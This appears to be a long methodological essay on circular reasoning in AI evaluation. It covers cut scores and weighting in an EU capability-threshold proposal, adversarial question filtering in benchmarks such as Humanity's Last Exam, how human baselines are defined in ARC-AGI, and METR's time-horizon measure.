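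Suppose four models score 3.1, 2.8, 2.5 and 1.4 on a test, and officials consider the top three the most advanced. They set the cut score at 2.0 so that all three pass, and those three then count as having high-impact capabilities. If officials had considered only the top two the most advanced, they would have set the cut score at 2.6, and only those two would have counted. For the models that officials used to set the cut score, the result therefore reflects only the officials' earlier judgment.

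Officials' judgment can still conflict with the scores if they exclude a model that scores higher than one they include. For example, if they consider the models at 3.1 and 2.5 advanced but not the one at 2.8, no cut score will produce their list, and they must reconsider either the list or the formula. The scores therefore limit which groups officials can choose, but don't determine the cut score.

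Hobbhahn and colleagues are open about this judgement. They say that the enforcement authority should choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, and they describe their own choice of GPT-4o as arbitrary. People may later cite the resulting classification as a scientific finding. Officials could reduce this risk by announcing a rule before they see the scores, for example that the cut score will always be one point below the highest score in the table. The one-point margin would still be a policy choice, but officials could no longer adjust it to fit a list of models they had in mind.

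Choosing benchmarks involves a smaller circularity. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models come within one percentage point of its maximum score. Read literally, this rule requires officials to know the most capable models before they can choose the benchmarks that identify them. Using the three highest scorers on the benchmark itself would fix the problem. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that a good benchmark is one AI companies use to compare frontier models, though they acknowledge that such signs can be arbitrary and open to cherry-picking. Relying on this sign gives those companies some influence over the test that will classify them.

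### How far the weights depend on the table

The choice of models also affects the formula before anyone picks a reference. The averages, standard deviations and weights all come from the table, so adding or removing other companies' models can change how much a given model's mathematics score counts.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much changes of this sort affected their ranking. They measured agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs reversed order.

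| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to the scores, standard deviation 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| The same, 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed at random (average of 100 trials) | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed at random (average of 100 trials) | 0.81 |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call the analysis preliminary and ask for a more rigorous one. The results do show that the broad ranking is stable enough that dropping a benchmark won't move a strong model to the bottom.

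But a regulator needs to know which models are above the reference model, and most of the 528 pairs are irrelevant to that. A model near the reference score can easily cross it. Mistral Large scored 0.94 against GPT-4o's 0.99, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, less than the smallest amount of noise in the tests, would have closed the gap.

Removing models at random is also a mild test, because the remaining models are on average a fair sample of the originals. Real updates would be selective, since a regulator would probably add strong new models and drop weak old ones. If the regulator kept only the 17 models with above-average scores and repeated the standardising and the principal component analysis, the weights calculated from the published table would be roughly 8.2 for MMLU-Pro, 4.8 for GPQA-diamond, 3.2 for MATH-level-5 and 8.9 for HumanEval. The better models have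 similar scores on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, so small differences on those benchmarks would have a large effect on the overall score.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both beat GPT-4o on the two science and mathematics benchmarks and lose to it on the other two. They rank above GPT-4o and qualify under the published weights, but rank below it and don't qualify under the new ones. The reference model and all benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

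Faulty runs can have a similar effect. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens, the units of text a model produces, before giving an answer. Such a low score misplaces one model and widens the spread of scores on that benchmark, which reduces the benchmark's weight for every other model. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures. A careful implementation would remove the faulty runs, but the weights would still depend on which models were in the table.

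They also acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what the combined score means, and that the components may not be stable because collections of models and benchmarks change so quickly. They add that the method identifies only high-impact capabilities, and they leave open whether it is suitable for deciding that a model poses systemic risk. They advise lawmakers to write any policy so that a better method can replace this one.

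Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose a simpler version, mainly because it is easier to understand, and expect it to lose very little accuracy. It would also fix the unstable weights. The authority puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and may set the weights itself. With equal weights of 0.25, Gemini 1.5 Flash averages 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.64, and dropping weak models from the table can't reverse that order. Officials would have to defend the weights as a judgement, but that seems better than having them shift whenever the table changes.

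### Capability or size

Other researchers have extracted general factors from collections of AI models, with very different results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford by Ryan Kearns, reviews several of these studies. Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found three factors, the largest of which explained 33% of the variation that the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by subjective criteria, which left 591. They found one general factor that explained 66% of the variation in scores. The studies used different benchmarks and methods, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

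Kearns doubts that AI models form a population in the way that people do. Companies may release only the models that did well in private testing, so the weaker ones never enter the data. The set of available models also changes much faster than human abilities do. And larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so whatever all the scores have in common may simply reflect model size.

He tested this last idea on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. He first fitted a latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology that treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that task. Principal component analysis does not allow for such errors. One factor explained 72% of the shared variation. Model size, measured as the logarithm of the number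 of parameters (the internal numbers that a developer adjusts in training), accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Each hidden capability depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size and partly on other things. The capabilities then determine the score on a task through an S-shaped curve:

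score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the mix of capabilities that the task requires, *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and *c* is the score from guessing. The curve runs from the guessing rate to 100%, as scores on multiple-choice questions do.

With this model, three factors replaced the single large one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size, but his results support a weaker conclusion. When he fitted the S-shaped curve without size, he already found three main factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split the large factor, and adding size changed little. The tasks also still have much in common after the effect of size is removed, with their average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.48.

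Kearns then compared how well the two approaches predict scores on a new task. He hid one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the top 20%. The structured capabilities model did better than principal component analysis on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The data cover only open models that anyone can download, so they leave out the closed commercial models that were among the most advanced.

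The thesis still raises a serious question about whether the first principal component used in the European proposal mostly measures model size. If it did, the benchmarks would add little to the compute figure, since larger models generally take more computation to train. At least one pair in the 33-model table suggests that the component measures something more. Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, scored 1.11, while Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters scored 0.52.

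A regulator could plot the combined score against training computation for every model where both are known. If the points lay close to a single curve, running the benchmarks would hardly be worth the expense. Any models far above the curve would be more capable than expected from their training computation, and a compute threshold is most likely to miss these models.

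## Which questions go into the test

Any ranking of models by benchmark score depends on which questions are in the benchmark. Benchmark makers usually want hard questions, because strong models get nearly everything right on an ordinary test. An easy way to find them is *adversarial filtering*, which means giving a large pool of questions to a chosen set of models (here called filter models) and keeping only the questions those models answer wrongly.

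### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the exam as a response to saturation, where models quickly reach near-perfect scores on existing tests.

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), competing for prizes of up to $5,000 and co-authorship of the paper. Before submitting a question, the contributor had to try it on four filter models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions without images also went to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

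The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the initial screening. Some attempts were revisions of earlier ones, because the guidelines encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the 13,000 questions in two rounds. The public set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers hold back a private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

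These were the scores at launch:

| Model | Used as a filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". An exact-answer question entered the set only after all four filter models had failed it once. Those models scored above zero at launch because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Grok 2, which was not a filter model, scored only 3.0%, so the questions were hard for at least one other model too.

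The paper also presents the low scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. The filter models' scores can't show this, because better filter models would also have scored close to zero under the same rule. The share of logged attempts that produced a question that got past the filter is more informative. It was about 19%, and would presumably have been smaller with better models.

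The launch scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Phan and colleagues expected the scores to become outdated quickly, and thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

### A thousand questions and two models

An invented example shows how much of a low score can come from the filter. A model takes a pool of 1,000 questions. It always solves 400, never solves another 400, and has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the other 200 on every attempt. On average it gets 400 + 100 = 500 right, an accuracy of 50%.

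The tester runs the model once and keeps the questions the model got wrong. These are the 400 it never solves and about 100 of the coin-toss questions. Its score on these roughly 500 questions is 0%, because the tester kept only its failures. On a second run, the model still fails the 400 but solves about half of the other 100, so it scores about 50 out of 500, or 10%.

A stricter filter lowers the second figure. If the tester keeps only questions that the model fails *k* times in a row, its expected score on a further run is

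(100 / 2ᵏ) / (400 + 200 / 2ᵏ)

which is 10% after one failure, 5.6% after two and 2.9% after three. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 50% in every case.

Suppose a second model also solves half the pool, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. The questions the first model fails are then no harder for the second model than any others, so it scores about 50% on the kept set. Judged only by the filtered results, it would seem five times as good as the first model. Even a model that solves 30% of the pool would beat the first one by 30% to 10% if its strengths were also unrelated.

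Real models tend to fail on some of the same questions. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compared which multiple-choice questions different models got right, and found correlations between pairs of models of 0.40 to 0.52. If two models each solve half the pool, and *r* is the correlation between their right and wrong answers, the second model's expected score on the first one's failures is

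½ × (1 − *r*)

As the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.52, the score falls from 30% to 24%. Two runs of the first model have a correlation of 0.8, which gives the 10% found above. A close relative of the filter model, such as the next version from the same developer, would probably score between 10% and 24%.

Some filters are milder. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, started with 2,200 questions and kept for manual review the 1,013 that at most half of its four filter models answered correctly. *HeurekaBench* (2026) dropped only the multiple-choice questions that both of its filter models got right, to make it harder for models to answer from memory. Under either rule, the filter models' average score on the remaining questions can't exceed 50% in the selection run, however able the models are. For ARCH-B, it was about 36%.

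### Double dipping

The first model's 0% is a case of double dipping, which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues defined in 2009 as "the use of the same data for selection and selective analysis" (quoted in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*). A fresh run corrects the score to 10%, but more fresh runs won't bring it back to 50%, because the model can't solve 400 of the 500 questions. The rest of the shortfall comes from an unrepresentative sample, which the tester can correct only by using other questions.

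Choosing models by their scores can also cause double dipping. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the winner's curse on leaderboards, where the model in first place probably got there partly by luck, so its score overstates its ability. In simulations, a statistical correction reduced the overstatement, but models of nearly equal ability remained hard to rank.

### The 2021 experiment

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of filtering by scoring the same 18 models on full and filtered versions of four datasets. The models are now outdated, since the largest had 1.5 billion parameters. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

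Their filter, a modified version of an algorithm called AFLite, works as follows:

1. Give a filter model a little training on the task, and record the internal numbers with which it represents each question.
2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the answers from those numbers, each on a different random part of the training questions.
3. Remove the test questions that more than a set share of the classifiers answer correctly.
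4. Repeat until a round removes few questions.

Phang and colleagues used each of the 18 models as the filter, then scored fully trained versions of all 18 on every filtered set.

Stronger filter models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. On the full MNLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On the common-sense sets, the stronger models still tended to score higher.

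Some of this reshuffling is noise, because a few questions can change the order when every model scores between 35% and 45%. But noise would move some models up and others down, and Phang and colleagues also found a shift in one direction. They compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by a model built on the same pretrained base. Almost all the models ranked lower on the filtered set, typically by several places, and none ranked higher. The tested models were trained separately from the filter models, so sharing a pretrained base was enough to cause the penalty.

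Filtering also left a higher share of questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and they agreed less on the questions left by stronger filter models. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A filter will tend to keep mislabelled questions, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 20 of the 1,000 questions in the invented example had a wrong answer key and the model knew the true answers, all 20 would remain, and their share would rise from 2% to 4%. Reference answers written by models can add further errors, which are a scoring issue.

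The study also covered ANLI, a dataset that people wrote while checking whether a model got each question wrong, much as the contributors to Humanity's Last Exam did. In ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model people had been writing against, scored markedly below it. A model that didn't know the answers would score near chance, so this result suggests that selecting questions this way lowered RoBERTa-Large's score in particular.

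### The same effect in newer models

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a similar pattern with current models, using a filter with a different purpose. Ovcharov started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges and wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the four options alone. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tried each set of options eight times, with the options shuffled, and Ovcharov dropped any question it got right five or more times, which left 8,128.

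On those items, with the questions still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%. Some models choose one position, such as option A, more often than the others, so Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from this tendency alone and subtracted it from the model's actual score. GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 percentage points above this baseline, and Haiku was 4.3 points below.

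The filter found real flaws, since 11 of the 12 other models in the main comparison did far better than chance on the options Ovcharov had rejected. But it removed the flaws that Haiku could exploit and left many that only a stronger model could exploit.

Filtering also affected scores when the models were given the questions. In a sample of 600, Haiku answered 80.5% of the rejected questions correctly and 57.5% of the kept ones, while GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. A test using only the kept questions would therefore show a gap of 38 points between the two models, compared with about 16 on the rejected ones.

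### A check for filter bias in 2026

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of bias in their own benchmark, *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They gave 3,350 candidate requests to five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Because this filter keeps requests that these models handled well, any bias should raise the scores of their families.

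They compared three groups on a safety scale from 1 to 10:

- Group A, 15 models from the five filter families, averaged about 7.3.
- Group B, three general models from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2), averaged 6.2.
- Group C, six models specialised in medicine, averaged 5.1.

The filter families did better, which is what we would expect if the filter were biased. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to real differences in safety, because two families account for it. Claude models averaged 8.8 and GPT models 8.75. Qwen was about level with Group B, and Gemini and DeepSeek were below it. With each model counted once, the difference between Groups A and B was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.30).

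The comparison can't separate bias from quality, though. Claude and GPT models may be safer, or the filter may have helped them, or both. Gemini and DeepSeek could also have benefited and would then have scored even lower without the filter. With only three models in Group B, the test had little chance of detecting a bias. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the true difference could be almost zero or very large. Group C adds little evidence because specialised training may have changed its models' behaviour, and at least two of the six are Qwen models with further training.

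Liu and colleagues also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that was both a filter and a test subject, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. But Opus 4.1 may just be the safer model. Judging by the family average, the third Claude model, 3.5 Haiku, scored about 8.0, so the filter model came second of three. Models from the filter families also wrote the test conversations. Liu and colleagues checked three of those families and found that none did better on conversations its own members had written. They accept that they can't rule out some remaining effect of the filter.

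The filter may also have made every model look safer than it is, which a comparison between groups would not reveal. Liu and colleagues dropped clearly unethical requests when four of the five models complied with them, so the benchmark may lack some of the requests that models handle worst. Medical professionals reviewed the final test cases, but they couldn't restore requests that the filter had removed.

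### Why testers filter anyway

A test that everyone passes can't separate strong models. Suppose two models solve 98% and 99% of 1,000 ordinary questions. They differ by ten questions, and a few wrong answer keys could hide that difference. If all their errors fall among the same 50 hard questions, the models score 60% and 80% on those 50. Dropping the other 950 questions adds no information about the two models, but the tester now knows what kind of question to write. A thousand questions as hard as those 50 would separate the models by about 200 questions.

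Filtering also saves expert time. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had 13,000 questions to read, instead of more than 70,000 logged attempts. These are good reasons to filter, and testers can measure and partly correct the distortions that filtering causes.

### Repairs

The easiest fix is to discard the answers used for filtering and run the filter models again, so that the same answers aren't used both to select questions and to score models. Phan and colleagues did this for Humanity's Last Exam, which is why their table has no zeros. They kept the questions that models then got right, because removing them would have lowered the scores again.

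Testers can also leave the filter models out of the ranking, or at least mark them. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a filtered set's difficulty with the models that filtered it. Leaving out related models too would be safer but often impractical. For Humanity's Last Exam, that would mean excluding every model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Filtering with several models spreads the penalty more evenly, though Phang and colleagues expect such a filter to still favour questions that people disagree about.

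A better repair is to report a random sample of the unfiltered pool beside the hard set. In the invented example, the tester would see this:

| | 500 kept questions | 500 dropped questions | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model, first run | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Filter model, fresh run | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Equally able model with unrelated strengths | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows that the two models are equally able, which can't be seen from the hard set alone. The tester can run a random 100 of the dropped questions, rather than all of them, and still estimate the whole-pool score to within about five percentage points. The dropped questions need the same human review as the kept ones, or differences in quality will look like differences in difficulty. The pool is also biased if the question writers were trying to defeat the filter models, as they were for Humanity's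 Last Exam.

The remaining fix is to define difficulty without using the results of the model being tested. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* counts a question as hard for a given model if fewer than a quarter of the other models answered it correctly. This prevents a model's own errors from determining which questions count as hard for it, but the other models may include relatives that share those errors. Each model also gets a slightly different set of hard questions, which makes comparisons between models less direct.

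Testers can avoid the problem by defining difficulty without using models. They could sort multiplication problems by the number of digits, logic puzzles by the number of steps in the shortest solution, or tasks by how long they take skilled people. If models then answered the "hard" questions easily, that would be a real finding, because testers didn't select those questions based on models' failures.

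### What a filtered score can support

High scores on a filtered set are easier to interpret than low ones. If a later model answers most of Humanity's Last Exam correctly without having seen the answers, it can do something that the models used to filter the questions couldn't reliably do. Low scores by the filter models mostly reflect the selection rule. A low score by an unrelated model is evidence that these questions are hard for it, but doesn't show how well it would do on the subject as a whole.

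Comparisons between models are reasonably fair if none of them is related to a model used to filter the questions, or if all are related to about the same degree. Even then, the comparisons apply only to questions filtered this way. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Progress over time is harder to judge, because the earliest scores often belong to the filter models. In the invented example, replacing the first model with the equally able second one would raise the score from 10% to 50% with no gain in ability. On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1, a filter model, scored 7.8%. That difference may be partly progress and partly an effect of using o1 to help choose the questions. A chart of progress should start with the first model that wasn't a filter, because later gains between such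 models don't have this problem.

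## Which people the models are compared with

If a model solves 70% of a set of puzzles, readers will want to know whether most people solve 30% of them or 99%. Testers therefore measure a *human baseline*, which is the performance of a stated group of people, such as "experts", "novices" or simply "humans", on the same tasks. The baseline becomes circular when testers use people's success on those tasks to decide who counts as an expert or which tasks count as solvable.

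### Experts and novices chosen by their scores

Suppose 100 people each try 20 puzzles, and each person has a 70% chance of solving any one of them. About 24 people will solve 16 or more by luck. If the tester calls these 24 the experts, the experts' average is about 83%. A model with the same 70% chance on each puzzle then appears to be 13 points below expert level, although it is as good as all 100 people. On 20 new puzzles, the experts would average about 70% too.

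Real people differ in ability, so real top scorers would keep part of their lead on a second test. But their first scores would still overstate their ability, for the same reason that a model's score on questions it has just failed understates its ability.

Defining novices as the people who fail a task is worse, because it can show uplift (the gain in people's success when they have a model) even when the model doesn't help. Suppose each of 100 people has a 30% chance of completing a task on any attempt. The tester classes the 70 who fail as novices, gives them a useless model, and lets them try again. About 21 succeed, so the group's success rate rises from 0% to 30%, and the tester could wrongly attribute the whole increase to the model.

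### How papers define experts

Many researchers don't say how they identified their experts. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on building machine learning systems, found by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert". In 51 of them, they found no explicit definition other than circular ones like "an expert in X field". In 29 of those, they couldn't infer a definition from the rest of the text either. Where they did find a basis, it was usually a job (31 papers), a degree or certificate (30) or work experience (20), sometimes in combination. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

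Most of these experts labelled data, supplied facts or tried out a system, so the figures aren't a rate for human baselines. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from research on measurement and AI evaluation and applied it to 115 human baselines. They conclude that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, even though researchers often claim "super-human" performance.

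A tester who hasn't defined "expert" can decide who counts as one after seeing the scores, and readers have no way to tell. This makes an undefined group a problem, even though it isn't circular in itself.

Formal qualifications avoid that problem but can pick the wrong people. Díaz and Smith describe a study that compared social work graduate students with local community members at identifying Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed. A tester has to choose a qualification that fits the claim, which won't always be a degree.

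### Puzzles that humans can solve

In the ARC-AGI tests, whether a task stays depends on whether people can solve it. The designers want tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then uses it to complete one or more new pairs, called test pairs.

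In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public. They kept a task only if at least two people, working independently, solved one or more of its test pairs within their first two attempts. After selection and a further round of validation, between 2 and 10 people had tried each task in the final set, and at least two had solved it.

The 100% figure therefore largely reflects the rule for including tasks. If people had found the candidate tasks much harder, fewer would have been kept, but the figure would still have been 100%. The rule did not fix the average scores, which are much lower. Across all candidates, including those later dropped, people solved 62% of the test pairs they attempted. For the final set, Chollet and colleagues report 66% of attempted test pairs, or 75% when they aggregate by task. These averages are flawed because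 any look at a task lasting more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so people who looked briefly at a puzzle and moved on were counted as failing it.

How much the entry rule demands depends on how many people try each task. If each person has a probability *p* of solving a task and *n* people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

If a benchmark includes a task only when at least two people solve it, a task that one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of being included when ten people try it, but only a 4% chance when two people do. The same task could therefore count as "human-solvable" in one study and not in another, even if both studies drew their participants from the same population.

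The 100% is also a group score. If two people out of ten solve each task, and the pair varies from task to task, the group scores 100%, although its members average 20% and perhaps none of them could solve half the tasks. A model's score normally comes from one system working alone. To get a figure comparable to the group's 100%, a tester would need to measure the share of tasks that at least two out of ten models can solve.

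Two other studies did not filter their tasks by human success, so the group figures they report are findings. *H-ARC* (2024) gave the original ARC tasks to randomly assigned online participants, about ten per task, with three attempts each. At least one person solved 98.8% of the tasks. *ARCANA* (2026) is a set of 200 analogy puzzles, some of which need outside knowledge, such as Kepler's second law. At least two people solved 96% of them, allowing for typing errors, while the average score was 69%. *ARCANA* kept the eight puzzles that fewer than two people solved, although dropping them would have raised the group figure to 100%.

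### Leaving out the people who fail

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have several levels and no instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says that ten members of the public tried each game, and that it considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. It returned the other games to their developers for changes. The foundation recorded 486 participants and 414 candidate games, and the final sets contain 135 games. Some of the excluded games may have passed the human test, since a developer may drop or revise a game for other reasons.

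The abstract contrasts people, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that scored below 1% in March 2026. AI scores have risen a lot since then, but the two figures still measure different things, because the 100% is the share of games that at least one person could finish, while the AI score measures how few actions a system needs on each level compared with a human baseline.

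That baseline leaves out everyone who failed. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it from fewest actions to most. The baseline is the number of actions taken by the person just below the middle, such as the third of four. To score a model on the level, the foundation divides the baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result, capping the score at 115%.

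Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40. A model that takes 80 actions scores (40/80)², or 25%. If the ten people were scored by the same formula, with zero for the six who didn't finish, they would average roughly 40%. "Human level" here means the performance of a typical person who finishes, although most people in this example don't finish.

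There are good reasons for these choices. A puzzle that nobody can solve may be broken, and two independent solutions are decent evidence that it isn't. People also fail because they are bored. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, half of the unsuccessful attempts that ended within 20 minutes lasted less than five minutes. The foundation also excluded a few participants who rushed through the games, apparently because they had misunderstood the payment scheme.

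It is hard to separate people who aren't trying from people who can't do the task. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) used three of its simplest puzzles to identify participants who weren't trying. Some people may fail such a puzzle because they find it difficult, and excluding them raises the human average. A tester who excludes anyone should set the rule in advance and report the average with and without the excluded people.

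### METR's time horizon

Timing people on tasks also gives a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on which models fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, used this idea to create a widely quoted measure, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

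The calculation has four steps:

1. Ask skilled people to do each task, and time them.
2. Take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For two people who take 1 hour and 4 hours, this is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours.
3. Run the model on every task about eight times and record whether it succeeds.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones, and read off where it crosses 50%.

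If *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when *p* is 50%. On the right, α reflects how able the model is, and β reflects how much its success falls each time the task doubles in length. Both come from fitting the curve to the results.

If a hypothetical model has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, the right side is zero when log₂ *t* is 6, so the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% success rate at about 13 minutes, a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about that size for real models, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can be trusted with one-hour tasks.

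Now suppose that METR had timed people who work twice as fast. Every human time is halved, but the model's successes and failures are the same:

| Human time, original group | Human time, faster group | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 77% |
| 32 minutes | 16 minutes | 65% |
| 64 minutes | 32 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 64 minutes | 35% |
| 256 minutes | 128 minutes | 23% |

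The model now reaches 50% at 32 minutes, so its horizon has halved even though the model hasn't changed. Halving *t* lowers log₂ *t* by one for every task, so the fit gives α = 3.0 with the same β, and the horizon is 2⁵ minutes.

The *growth* in horizons depends less on which people are chosen. If every human time is halved, every model's horizon is halved too, and the doubling time stays the same. This holds only if the faster people are faster by the same factor on every task. If they were faster by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones, the doubling time would change.

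### Whose time it is

METR chose its participants by background, so its definition of the group isn't circular. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, which take under a minute.

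The outside contractors were skilled but new to the particular projects. Kwa and colleagues compared them with the maintainers of one of METR's own software repositories on five real issues from it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If that ratio held for every task, a 64-minute horizon measured with contractors would be between 4 and 13 minutes for maintainers. Five issues can't establish the ratio, but they do show that any measure of "human time" needs to specify which people were timed. The models' results on these issues were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

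Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, although another passage in the paper gives a total of about 460 attempts for most of these tasks. On the shortest tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, after METR had dropped five of its 71 draft tasks because more than one person failed them.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out failed attempts. Measuring how success depends on time for every task would have needed far more attempts. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise or giving up early because the payment scheme made moving on more profitable.

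Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 1 hour and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2 hours. If the other two counted as 8 hours each, which is less than they would have needed, the mean would be 4 hours. Leaving out failures therefore understates models' horizons, and Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time.

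Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the participants themselves, with failures included. It was about 1.5 hours, although the participants were paid to spend up to 8 hours on a task. They consider this artificially low because of the payment scheme, and warn against comparing it directly with models' horizons. Still, a model with a two-hour horizon hasn't been shown to match a person given two hours, because METR's timings only include people who succeeded.

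### Where the human times run out

Reliable human completion times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its test with 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all the tasks use a value supplied by an expert because METR couldn't get valid timings. An estimate isn't circular if the person making it hasn't seen how models did, but errors in the times for long tasks could change both the strongest models' time horizons and the trend.

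METR also says its confidence intervals are still very wide. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. When METR changed the tasks, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, and says the exercise showed the importance of defining that range.

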